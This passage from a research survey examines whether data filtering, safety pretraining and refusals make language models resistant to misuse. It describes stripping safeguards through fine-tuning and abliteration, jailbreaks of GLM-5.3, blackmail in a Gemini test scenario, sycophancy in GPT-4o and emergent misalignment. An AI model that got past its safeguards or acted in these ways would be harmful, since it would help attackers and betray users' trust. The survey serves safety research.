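Circuit breaking addresses this gap. Filtered models with circuit breaking added did poorly even when the prompt contained the answer. They also resisted prompts containing worked examples better than models that were only filtered, which had been weak against them. Filtering adds resistance to fine-tuning, which circuit breaking lacks.

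The combination failed when the team both fine-tuned the models and gave them the abstracts, and no model they tested withstood this attack. Fine-tuning presumably disabled the circuit breaking, and the abstracts then supplied the missing facts.

This matters less when a search tool can find the information, because the user could probably find it without the model. For a hosted model, the ability to use supplied text could even be an advantage, because a developer could connect a filtered model to a specialist database only for vetted scientists.

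### Whether filtering gets stronger with scale

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested filters on models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small have too little knowledge of weapons to test, so the researchers filtered out medical content and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. They also filtered individual tokens, so a history article with one paragraph on surgery keeps its other paragraphs. They either excluded the medical tokens from the training loss or replaced them with a placeholder.

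They express the result as a slowdown, meaning how many times more computing a filtered model needs to match an ordinary model on medical text. For the largest models, it was over 7,000 with token filtering and about 30 with document filtering. The slowdown grew with model size because the filtered models improved more slowly at medicine as they got bigger. Suppose that loss on medical text falls with training compute C as A·C^(−a) for ordinary models and as B·C^(−b) for filtered ones. The slowdown is then

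S(C) = (B/A)^(1/a) · C^(1 − b/a)

The slowdown grows with C whenever b is smaller than a. If b were half of a, a hundredfold increase in compute would make the slowdown ten times larger.

The 7,000-fold slowdown comes from comparing two models trained from scratch. An attacker starts from a filtered model that already has a good command of language and biology, so the slowdown does not mean that the attacker has to repeat the pretraining 7,000 times. How much further training the attacker needs has to be measured separately.

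Maiwald's team, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), made that measurement on protein models. These models learn from amino-acid sequences instead of text, and developers usually release their weights. The team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering again had a larger effect on larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

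Fine-tuning on the removed proteins then restored the lost performance at every model size. For the 3-billion-parameter model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 processor and cost $47 to $79. That is less than 0.5% of the computing used in pretraining, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The cost rose three- to sixfold between the 650-million and the 3-billion-parameter models, but the larger model also takes about 4.6 times as much computing per token. Most of the increase may therefore be due to the model's size rather than to the knowledge being harder to restore.

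Someone attacking a protein model can also find data more easily, because public databases contain the viral sequences. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights. That justification looks weak for models of this kind.

### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Developers can still use filtered documents as examples of what the model should not learn. O'Brien's team tried a version of this by mixing false information about biological threats into the final stage of training. This did not convincingly improve on filtering and often raised the models' scores, perhaps because text that resembled biology helped them guess.

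Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with a blunter method. They removed the most medical 20% of the training data, then used part of it to train the model in reverse. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made medical text less probable. In outline,

θ ← θ + c · η · ∇ℓ(θ)

where θ is the model's weights, ℓ is its loss on the medical text, η is the current learning rate and c sets the strength. Ordinary training subtracts the gradient to lower the loss, and this step adds it to raise the loss.

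The table gives results for models with about 1 billion parameters. The second column shows how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be fine-tuned on to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. The last two columns show how much higher each model's loss on the correct answers to exam questions was than the unfiltered model's before that fine-tuning. A higher loss means the model gave those answers a lower probability. RMU is an unlearning method that the researchers applied to the filtered model after pretraining.

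| Method | Tokens to recover | Loss on medical answers | Loss on biology answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | +1.27 | +0.44 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | +3.04 | +1.01 |
| Document filtering and RMU | 0.15 million | +4.69 | +1.13 |
| Document filtering and suppression | 2.09 million | +4.09 | +0.59 |

Recovery took 20 times as much effort after suppression as after filtering alone, and suppression damaged performance in biology less than token filtering or RMU did. In the smallest models, with 113 million parameters, recovery took only three times as much effort as after filtering. The largest model used a lower suppression strength than the others, so the comparison across sizes is not perfectly controlled.

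In absolute terms, these are tiny amounts of training. With batches of the size used in *Deep Ignorance*, 2.09 million tokens is about 64 steps and 0.10 million is about three. O'Brien's filtered models withstood 10,000 steps, but the two studies measure recovery differently. O'Brien's team tested whether the model could answer questions. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted medical papers, which can improve as a model picks up their vocabulary and style, without learning much medicine. They also continued fine-tuning their two largest models well past the recovery point. The suppressed models were still worse at medical questions than the document-filtered models, but no longer worse than the token-filtered ones.

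The choice of test may also partly explain why results for token filtering disagree. Rathi and Radford report that it withstood adversarial fine-tuning ten times better than a leading unlearning method, but in the table its advantage over RMU is only about 1.5 times.

### Missing knowledge and trained habits

Casper and colleagues reviewed this literature and concluded that filtering out entire domains of science or engineering can create lasting safeguards, but filtering for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or refusal of harmful requests, does not. Filtering out narrow scientific topics does not seem to create lasting safeguards either, perhaps because a model can infer much of a narrow topic from related material left in the training data.

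The difference is in what fine-tuning has to supply. A chat model that refuses a harmful request already has the ability to answer it, so fine-tuning on a hundred examples can be enough to make it answer. If a model lacks a body of facts, the fine-tuning data must contain them. Toxic language requires no specialised facts, so any model that writes fluently and has learned what an insult is can produce one, even if its training data contained few.

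O'Brien and colleagues discuss two 2025 studies, by Maini et al. and Li et al., in which filtering toxic text from the pretraining data sometimes made safety-trained models easier to manipulate through prompts than unfiltered ones. Both groups suggested that a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to tendencies but not to precise knowledge. The medical experiments support their view, as Rathi and Radford report that models trained with medical tokens filtered out learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

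Filtering has also worked poorly in post-training. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied odd behaviours that Google's Gemini models acquired from SFT, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. For some small sets of prompts, dropping the prompts from the training data did not remove the behaviour, but having a different model write the responses did. Traces of a behaviour seem to be spread across much of a model's writing, so filtering out a few documents does not remove them all.

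### Teaching safe behaviour during pretraining

In an approach called safety pretraining, Maini and others rewrote risky web pages in addition to filtering. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Maini's team scored pages for risk, then rewrote moderately unsafe ones as safer versions with more context. The team turned highly unsafe pages into educational articles and dialogues in which an assistant refuses. The resulting model, SafeLM-1.7B, was trained on examples of safe behaviour throughout pretraining, in far greater quantity than any post-training set provides.

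The evidence on its durability is mixed. When O'Brien's team fine-tuned variants of a filtered model from this project, the variants did not consistently resist the fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. Shang's team found a large benefit. They gave SafeLM and its ordinary counterpart, SmolLM2-1.7B, the same safety post-training and then trained both on school mathematics. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 2.6% to 14.2% in the ordinary model, but only from 0.2% to 0.8% in SafeLM. SafeLM also did better when the mathematics data contained harmful examples, although 41% of harmful requests to it succeeded when those examples made up 40% of the data.

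Maini and others released several models pretrained with different safety measures, so the two teams may not have tested the same one. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compared these models and found that refusals survived direct changes to a model's internal activations better when pretraining combined filtering, rewriting, refusals and labels marking harmful text than when it relied on fewer of these. The study used only 50 harmful prompts per model, which is enough to show large differences but not to rank similar models. Qwen3, an ordinary open-weight chat model included for comparison, also kept its refusals, so safety pretraining is not the only way to make refusals withstand such changes.

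SafeLM is also much weaker than the ordinary model. After the same post-training, it scored 26.6% on MMLU and 21.1% on a common-sense test, where guessing would score 25% and 20%. The ordinary model scored 49.6% and 45.8%. Few developers would accept that loss to get durable refusals. A weaker model may also be less able to produce answers that a judge counts as harmful.

### Transferring pretrained safety to another model

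Shang's team therefore tried to move SafeLM's durability into better models. The better model, called the student, writes its own responses to prompts from the safety pretraining data. At every token, training then pulls the student's predictions p towards SafeLM's predictions q by minimising

E[ Σ_k KL( p_k ‖ q_k ) ]

The training loss is the same per-token KL divergence used to measure the depth of safety training. Because the student writes the responses, SafeLM also corrects it partway through bad answers, which ordinary refusal examples seldom cover. A second loss on ordinary instructions and safety examples preserves the student's usefulness. For students that split text into tokens differently from SafeLM, the researchers first matched the stretches of text that the tokens cover.

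The table compares ordinary safety post-training with this transfer. The middle columns give the average share of harmful requests that succeeded before and after one pass through the mathematics data.

| Model | Safety method | Before | After | Average ability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM-1.7B | Safety pretraining | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Post-training | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0 |
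| SmolLM2-1.7B | Transfer | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Post-training | 0.6% | 18.7% | 51.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Transfer | 1.7% | 11.6% | 51.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Post-training | 0.5% | 16.7% | 52.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Transfer | 0.4% | 11.9% | 54.5 |

Two control experiments support the result. When the teacher was a model with ordinary safety post-training, the SmolLM2 student ended at 15.8%, so extra training of this form is not enough by itself. When the student learned from responses SafeLM had written, it ended at 15.5%, even though it had looked almost perfectly safe beforehand.

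Transfer keeps only part of the benefit, and keeps less of it in the Llama models than in the model related to SafeLM. It also gives little protection against deliberate misuse. Once a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the transferred model did no better than one with ordinary post-training. The method suits a developer who expects customers to fine-tune a model for innocent purposes.

Shang and colleagues also used a *Deep Ignorance* model as the teacher to train an existing 7-billion-parameter chat model to unlearn dangerous biology. The chat model's score on the version of WMDP-Bio without visible options fell to 31.3% and was 32.0% after mathematics training. With RMU, the same training raised the score from 28.1% to 36.3%. Because the chat model had already learned the material during pretraining, the transfer may have hidden the knowledge without removing it. Fine-tuning on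 biology could show which happened, but the published test used only mathematics.

### Filtering in released models

Several large developers say they filter pretraining data for safety. O'Brien and colleagues complain that none of them disclose how they filter, how much they remove, or how this affects the model. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a released model lacks knowledge of a subject or was only trained not to discuss it.

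Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and others (2025) found pretraining data filtering ineffective in OpenAI's worst-case test of its open-weight gpt-oss models. This is one of the few reported results on filtering. The filter may have been too narrow, or the models may have been capable enough to reconstruct the missing information. Because so little has been published about the method, the result is better evidence about that filter than about filtering in general.

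The AI company Thinking Machines, which released the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026, is studying whether developers can separate dangerous capabilities from general ones. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) calls reducing dangerous capabilities through data curation or post-training "an active research question rather than an established solution". The company released Inkling after concluding from internal tests, outside testing and a fine-tuning study that the model was unlikely to add much risk beyond existing open-weight models.

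Harmful capabilities should be hardest to separate from useful ones in cybersecurity. Someone who can find a flaw in a program can patch it or exploit it, and both tasks draw on ordinary programming, which no developer would remove from the training data. Medicine has clearer boundaries, but every method Glarou and Jaggi compared still did some damage to biology capabilities. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit harmful capabilities so closely tied to useful ones.

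In August 2026, Thinking Machines offered researchers up to $50,000 in computing credits to work on such problems. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) asks for classifiers that find hazardous data without discarding large amounts of ordinary science, and for tests of what a model can still learn from the data that passes. For cybersecurity, it suggests looking for skills that help one side more than the other. Detecting intrusions and hardening systems may mostly help defenders, while evading detection mostly helps attackers. Researchers could fine-tune a model on defensive skills, measure how much its offensive ability also rises, and then check whether the gap between the two survives deliberate attempts to close it.

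## Judging a deployed chat model from its less restricted versions

People often judge a chat model by examining a version with fewer restrictions: its base model, a helpful-only version, or a copy whose safeguards someone has removed. Such versions can be good evidence of the chat model's capability (what it could do if it tried to help) but are much weaker evidence of its disposition (what it tends to do in normal use). How much a model knows about pathogens, for example, doesn't determine how willing it is to discuss them.

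### The safety gap

Researchers at FAR.AI, a non-profit, proposed a simple way to measure how much capability a model's refusals are holding back. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They estimate each side of that difference as

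effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right on WMDP, a multiple-choice exam on weapons-related facts. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests the model answers.

Suppose a hypothetical model answers 70% of the exam questions correctly and complies with 5% of dangerous requests, so its effective dangerous capability is 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. If removing its safeguards raises compliance to 95% and leaves accuracy unchanged, its effective dangerous capability rises to 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665. The safety gap is the difference, 0.63. A developer who tested only the released version would have measured about a twentieth of the model's effective dangerous capability without safeguards.

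Dombrowski and colleagues measured models' hazardous knowledge separately from their compliance. They tested knowledge with WMDP, whose multiple-choice questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. To rule out refusals, the researchers took whichever of the letters A to D had the highest probability as the model's answer, even if the model would otherwise have refused. To measure compliance, they used another language model to write 1,111 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and an automated judge to decide whether each response was a refusal.

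They then tested Llama 3 chat models with 1, 3, 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology exam rose from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Compliance with dangerous biology requests was typically below 5% in the released models and reached 95% in some of the modified ones. Effective dangerous capability therefore stayed below 0.05 in most of the released models, whatever their size, but rose with size after the safeguards were removed. The exception was the released 70-billion-parameter model, which complied unusually often. Qwen 2.5 models showed a similar pattern.

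The widening gap is not very surprising. If refusals keep the first product near zero at every model size, and someone can remove them at every size, the gap has to grow with accuracy, which is higher in larger models. It is more informative that accuracy stayed the same after the refusals were removed. This suggests that Meta's safety training changed which questions the models would answer without changing their knowledge.

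The formula also overstates the capability of weak models. A model that always complies but guesses at random on a four-option exam scores 0.25. With 95% compliance, the smallest and largest Llama models would score about 0.52 and 0.81 on the original formula, but 0.38 and 0.76 if accuracy were rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. The largest model would then have twice the effective capability of the smallest, rather than about one and a half times.

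Dombrowski and colleagues call the product only a proxy. It combines willingness to answer one set of questions with skill at answering a different set, and it will be too high if models do worse on truly dangerous questions than on harmless ones. Choosing the right option is also easier than writing out a correct answer.

The method of removing the safeguards also matters. When the researchers fine-tuned copies to remove them, a judge rated the copies' answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the original's, with smaller losses in larger models. Suppressing the refusal direction inside the network caused no such loss. Testing a clumsily modified copy can therefore lead someone to underestimate what the original model knows.

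### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

FAR.AI's test measures what a model can do once it stops refusing. An attacker with more money could also train the model to become better at dangerous tasks. OpenAI tried to simulate such an attacker before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the attempt, which assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

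The study covered biology and cybersecurity. It left out a third risk that OpenAI tracks, AI that improves itself, because the model was far from dangerous there. The threshold in each domain was the "High" level in OpenAI's risk framework. For biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The team first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with unsafe requests. This brought refusals close to 0% and preserved general ability. For biology, they then trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to use a web browser and answer specialist questions. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text.

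They mainly compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, one of OpenAI's most capable released models at the time, which the company had judged below High in both domains. For biology, they used a helpful-only version of o3 so that refusals would not distort the comparison. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. On outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and, with browsing, 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an earlier open-weight model.

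A released model's score can be misleading. On long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned version still fell short of experts on a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the team had built training data for that purpose.

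Cybersecurity training raised scores on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and they stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help. Most failures were lapses in general competence, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a good approach too early.

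OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either domain. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This was a far more serious test than counting refusals, but it can't prove that gpt-oss has no further dangerous ability. Such experiments give only a lower bound, because a better attacker might get more out of the same weights. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used small datasets and basic tools, and that they did not try putting back the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. They also fine-tuned only their own model, so they probably underestimated the worst case for rival open-weight models.

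### What the comparison with o3 can no longer settle

The finding that gpt-oss fell short of o3 is still valid for those two 2025 models, but it is much less useful as a standard for new releases because open-weight models have improved enormously since then. Wallace and colleagues wrote that every model they had evaluated was meaningfully below High in cybersecurity.

That changed in September 2026 with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build complete software exploits on its own. Anthropic had restricted access to its own Claude Mythos Preview five months earlier because of this ability. Vonk (2026) summarises the scores in *Open weights, no brakes*. GLM-5.3 built a full exploit for a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts and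 Mythos Preview in 56 of 410, a difference small enough to be chance.

Even before that release, open-weight models were catching up with closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

A developer who reported today that a fine-tuned model was weaker than o3 would be meeting a low standard, while a finding that it was stronger would show little about how dangerous it was. Comparisons with other open-weight models have the same problem. If each release only has to be about as capable as the last, many small increases in capability can add up to a very dangerous model without any single release standing out. Wallace and colleagues foresaw this and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as the risk a release adds.

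In 2025 OpenAI used o3 to write some of the biology training data. An attacker can now use much stronger models to write data, build tools and debug the training, so the 2025 figures don't measure how dangerous the same gpt-oss weights would be if an attacker fine-tuned them today.

### Why a base model is a poor upper bound

A base model has no safety training, but it can still understate what the chat model could do, because it often answers plain questions badly even when it has the knowledge. FAR.AI built its toolkit around chat-format models, and Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) note in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* that the toolkit may need adapting before it works on base models.

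Better prompting reduces this problem, but later training can also give a model abilities well beyond what anyone managed to elicit from its base model. VentureBeat's *GLM-5.3 is here with advanced cyber capabilities* reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, with far more post-training. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai said the model's cyber abilities emerged during that post-training. On Anthropic's second exploit test, which had 100 tasks, GLM-5.2 scored zero and GLM-5.3 scored 4%.

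There were only four tasks, and a score of zero out of 100 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, but the wider improvement is hard to doubt. Anyone who had used GLM-5.2 or its base model to set an upper limit on how capable those weights could become would have set it too low.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Did the extra training give GLM-5.3 new abilities, or did it make existing ones easier to reach? Researchers have argued about this for reinforcement learning in general since 2025. Most of the argument turns on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then

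pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success on one attempt | 10 attempts | 64 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 47% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 6.2% | 63% |

If a base model can solve everything the trained model solves when given enough attempts, training may only have made good answers more frequent. *NeuReasoner* (2026) calls this view "distribution sharpening", in which training concentrates probability on reasoning the base model could already produce.

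*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small base model got wrong when it always chose its most probable next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. When sampled 64 times on each problem, the base model solved all 29 at least once, and 23.5% of its attempts were correct.

That success rate also shows that the test was easy, because a model that solves a problem about one time in four was already close to being able to do it. The base model was also a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics.

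Research on how reasoning models think also supports the sharpening view. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) notes that base models already backtrack and check their work, and cites Venhoff and others (2025), who found that reasoning models mainly learn when to use these habits. It also cites Wang and others (2026), who recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning by starting a base model's answer with a short cue such as "Alright". The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that models allowed many attempts sometimes do no better after RLVR than before, or even worse. By contrast, training on a stronger model's answers raises the success rate over many attempts.

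The survey also gives a theoretical reason, that reinforcement learning never introduces token choices that the base model could not make. This is true but proves little, because a language model gives every token some probability, so every possible text, including a correct proof of any theorem, is already in its distribution. The practical question is how improbable the text is.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues the opposite, that reinforcement learning improves simple skills and so lets the model assemble chains of reasoning that the base model did not have. In artificial tasks designed to separate single skills from combinations of them, researchers have seen large gains in pass@k after training.

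Suppose, for example, that a task takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts, so it has only a 6% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, the model completes the task on 60% of single attempts. One researcher could say that training sharpened ten existing skills, and another that the model can now do something it effectively could not do before. Both would be correct descriptions of the same measurements.

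The amount of training also seems to matter. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, short training mostly taught the model to format its answers. After another 2,000 steps from an apparent plateau, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% even by a lenient standard. The researchers interpret this as a modest but real gain in reasoning. The survey favours a middle position, that reinforcement learning sharpens what a base model already does well and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its ability.

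For now, this middle position fits the evidence best. The results with small models and school mathematics provide little evidence about the very long training runs used for current frontier models, where many small improvements could compound over hundreds of steps.

In judging risk, the effort needed to reach an ability matters more than whether the ability is new. Rare success is useful if the user can recognise it. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional cybersecurity set. They thought a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when privately searching public code for flaws, but would hesitate to do so on a live system. In biology, a novice who receives 367 different protocols has no easy way to tell which one works, so training that makes the right answer come first could matter a great deal.

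### What a base model's disturbing text shows

Base models sometimes produce threats, cruelty or fantasies of power, and people often share such text as a glimpse of what the chat model secretly wants. The pseudonymous writer janus set out a better way to think about it in the 2022 essay *Simulators*, and Shanahan and others developed a similar view in *Role play with large language models* (2023). On this account, a base model predicts what many kinds of writers and characters would say, and the text so far determines which of them it continues. As an idealisation,

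π_base(y | x) = Σ_c P(c | x) · P(y | x, c)

Here x is the text so far, y is the continuation and c is a kind of writer or character. A story about a murderous computer puts more weight on murderous computers, so the model writes as one, while a medical textbook puts more weight on careful doctors. Neither continuation is the model's own opinion, because pretraining trains it to predict both kinds of text.

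Post-training then makes one character, the helpful assistant, much more probable than the others in nearly all conversations. This fits the earlier finding that a suitable prompt or a few opening words can make a base model behave like an assistant. It also helps explain emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model broadly misaligned, apparently by moving it towards a different character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., OpenAI, 2025) found a pattern of internal activity associated with a "toxic persona" in such models. The pattern strongly influenced the misaligned behaviour, and training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

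If post-training mainly changes how much weight a model gives each character, characters other than the assistant stay available. As a made-up example, suppose a hostile character has a weight of 0.01% at the start of a chat, and the conversation then fills with text that this character is 1,000 times more likely to write than the assistant is. By Bayes' rule, the character's odds rise from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10, which is a weight of about 9%. Real models follow the rule only roughly, and developers can lower the figure by training a model to return to the assistant's manner after a bad start.

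A disturbing sample from a less restricted version shows that the network can write such text, and that some prompt or further training might bring it out in the chat model. To learn how often that happens, researchers have to test the chat model itself over many realistic conversations, with its deployed tools and system prompt.

The text can still do harm. A chat model that controls someone's email account and briefly acts out a hostile character can do the same damage as one with a lasting hostile aim. The simulator account explains less of a model's behavior as reinforcement learning increases, because rewards can produce habits that no human author had.

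Good behaviour in a base model doesn't show that the deployed chat model will behave well either, because post-training can introduce bad behaviour, as it did in the Gemini models that Engels and Nanda studied.

Helpful-only versions and copies without safeguards are also poor evidence of a model's disposition. Someone has trained or altered them to comply, so their readiness to help with a crime reflects that change. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the developer of a popular tool for removing refusals, who says the tool turns a model into "an answering machine". That reasonably describes a model that stops refusing but otherwise stays the same. Fine-tuning on harmful data can go further and give a model a nastier character than it originally had, as the insecure-code experiments showed.

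### Hosted models: Fable and Mythos

Users of a hosted model interact with its weights together with filters, access rules and sometimes other models. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes Anthropic's two most capable models as "the same underlying model", but their safeguards and access rules differ. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone. Mythos has looser ones, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for it. Mowshowitz's review of the models' safety documentation, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), identifies the safeguards as the only difference between the models.

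A deployed model's restrictions need not be in its weights. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when users asked Fable 5, the version released in June, about certain topics, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, replied instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A tester who asked Fable 5 dangerous questions and got cautious or mediocre replies might therefore have been measuring Opus 4.8.

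Mythos and Fable share the same underlying model, so results from Mythos are excellent evidence of what Fable could do if its safeguards failed, but bad evidence of what an ordinary Fable user can get. Mythos also has safeguards, so its results may understate what the underlying model can do. Developers can test further with the helpful-only snapshots that some of them describe in system cards.

For a hosted model, the compliance figure in FAR.AI's formula should be measured on the whole service, including its filters. That figure can also change suddenly. Casper and colleagues recount that in April 2025, OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o after testers found that an update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. If someone stole the weights, they could run the model without the filters, so it would have to be judged like an open-weight model.

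### Open-weight models and their public variants

A developer can release filters along with a model's weights, but anyone who runs the model can switch the filters off. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, depending on the test, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was comparing a competitor's product with its own, so independent replication would be valuable. Stokel-Walker reports that after Anthropic's researchers removed GLM-5.3's restrictions, it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. Vonk puts the cost of removing them at about $1,200.

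Most people who want an unrestricted model can use one whose safeguards others have already removed. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) counted over 6,000 "abliterated" models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. The makers of these models altered the weights to suppress refusals. By July, according to Stokel-Walker, the site hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that their safeguards had been removed.

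These figures count uploads, many of which may be copies of the same model in different formats. Some may also work badly. For example, one developer reports that their altered GLM-5.3 still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. The labels also don't show who uses the models or why. Security researchers and novelists have legitimate reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse.

In October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive hacking, but similar models remained on the site. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the resulting models to everyone creates a separate risk. People who lack the skill or patience to make an unrestricted model can then get one.

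The refusal rate of an open-weight model as released therefore mostly shows how the model behaves for people who use it as the developer intended. An assessment of misuse should start from the most capable unrestricted copy an attacker could obtain or make.

### Valid and invalid inferences

These inferences are sound:

- A helpful-only version completes a dangerous task, so the chat model's weights probably contain most of the ability. The case is strongest when the two versions differ only in safety training.
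- A fine-tuned copy completes a dangerous task, so an attacker with similar data, skill and money could build one that does too.
- Mythos finds a software flaw, so Fable's safeguards are what stand between an ordinary user and that ability.
- A base model writes a convincing threat, so the chat model may be able to write one under some prompt or after further training.
- An open-weight model has a widely available variant that rarely refuses, so the original's refusal rate is no measure of how well it resists misuse.

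These are unsound:

- A base model answers a dangerous question badly, so the chat model cannot answer it well. The base model may have failed to treat the text as a question, and post-training may have added skill.
- A worst-case test found nothing alarming, so the model is safe to release for good. Better tools and training data can get more from the same weights later.
- A fine-tuned model is weaker than o3, so it poses little danger. That depends on how dangerous o3 was and on how much help the model gives on the task in question.
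- A copy without safeguards helps with anything, so the chat model secretly wants to cause harm. Whoever altered the copy made it comply.
- A base model produces a cruel character in one conversation in fifty, so the chat model is cruel 2% of the time. Post-training changes how often each character appears, and only tests of the chat model can show by how much.
- A hosted model refuses every dangerous request, so its weights would be safe to publish. The refusals may come from filters or from another model.

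## Finding out which training stage a released model comes from

Inferences like these work only if people know how each version was trained. Outsiders did not know this for two of the best-known models of 2022 and 2023. Many researchers spent months blaming RLHF for the behavior of one model that had never been trained with it, and the role of RLHF in the other is still partly guesswork.

The best evidence is the developer's documentation, if it names the exact model and the training method. Press reports can reveal things a developer would rather keep quiet, but reporters seldom use technical terms carefully. A model's behaviour is the weakest evidence, because different kinds of training can produce the same behaviour.

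### The mode-collapse post

In January 2022 OpenAI made its InstructGPT models the default on its API. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced the change and called RLHF the "core technique". The paper by Ouyang and colleagues then described the full procedure, which ends with PPO. Most readers concluded that text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model on the API, was an RLHF model.

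In November 2022 janus, who wrote *Simulators*, published a post about the strangely narrow outputs of text-davinci-002. The original title named RLHF as the cause, but the post is now called *Mysteries of mode collapse*. Mode collapse means that a model concentrates on a few outputs when many others would do. When janus asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 gave almost the same reply every time, saying that there was no one answer, and it often gave a single next token more than 99% probability. When janus edited the reply partway through, the model usually worked the edit in and then returned to nearly the same ending.

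Asking the models for a random integer between 0 and 100 gave a clearer test. The model text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97, while davinci, the GPT-3 base model, spread its probability fairly evenly with a slight preference for 42. Rewording the request changed text-davinci-002's favourite, which typically got between 10% and 70% of the probability, compared with about 1% if every number were equally likely.

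Some people suggested that the tuned model was just behaving as if someone had turned its temperature down. Temperature is a sampling setting, T, that changes the probability p_i of each token to

p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

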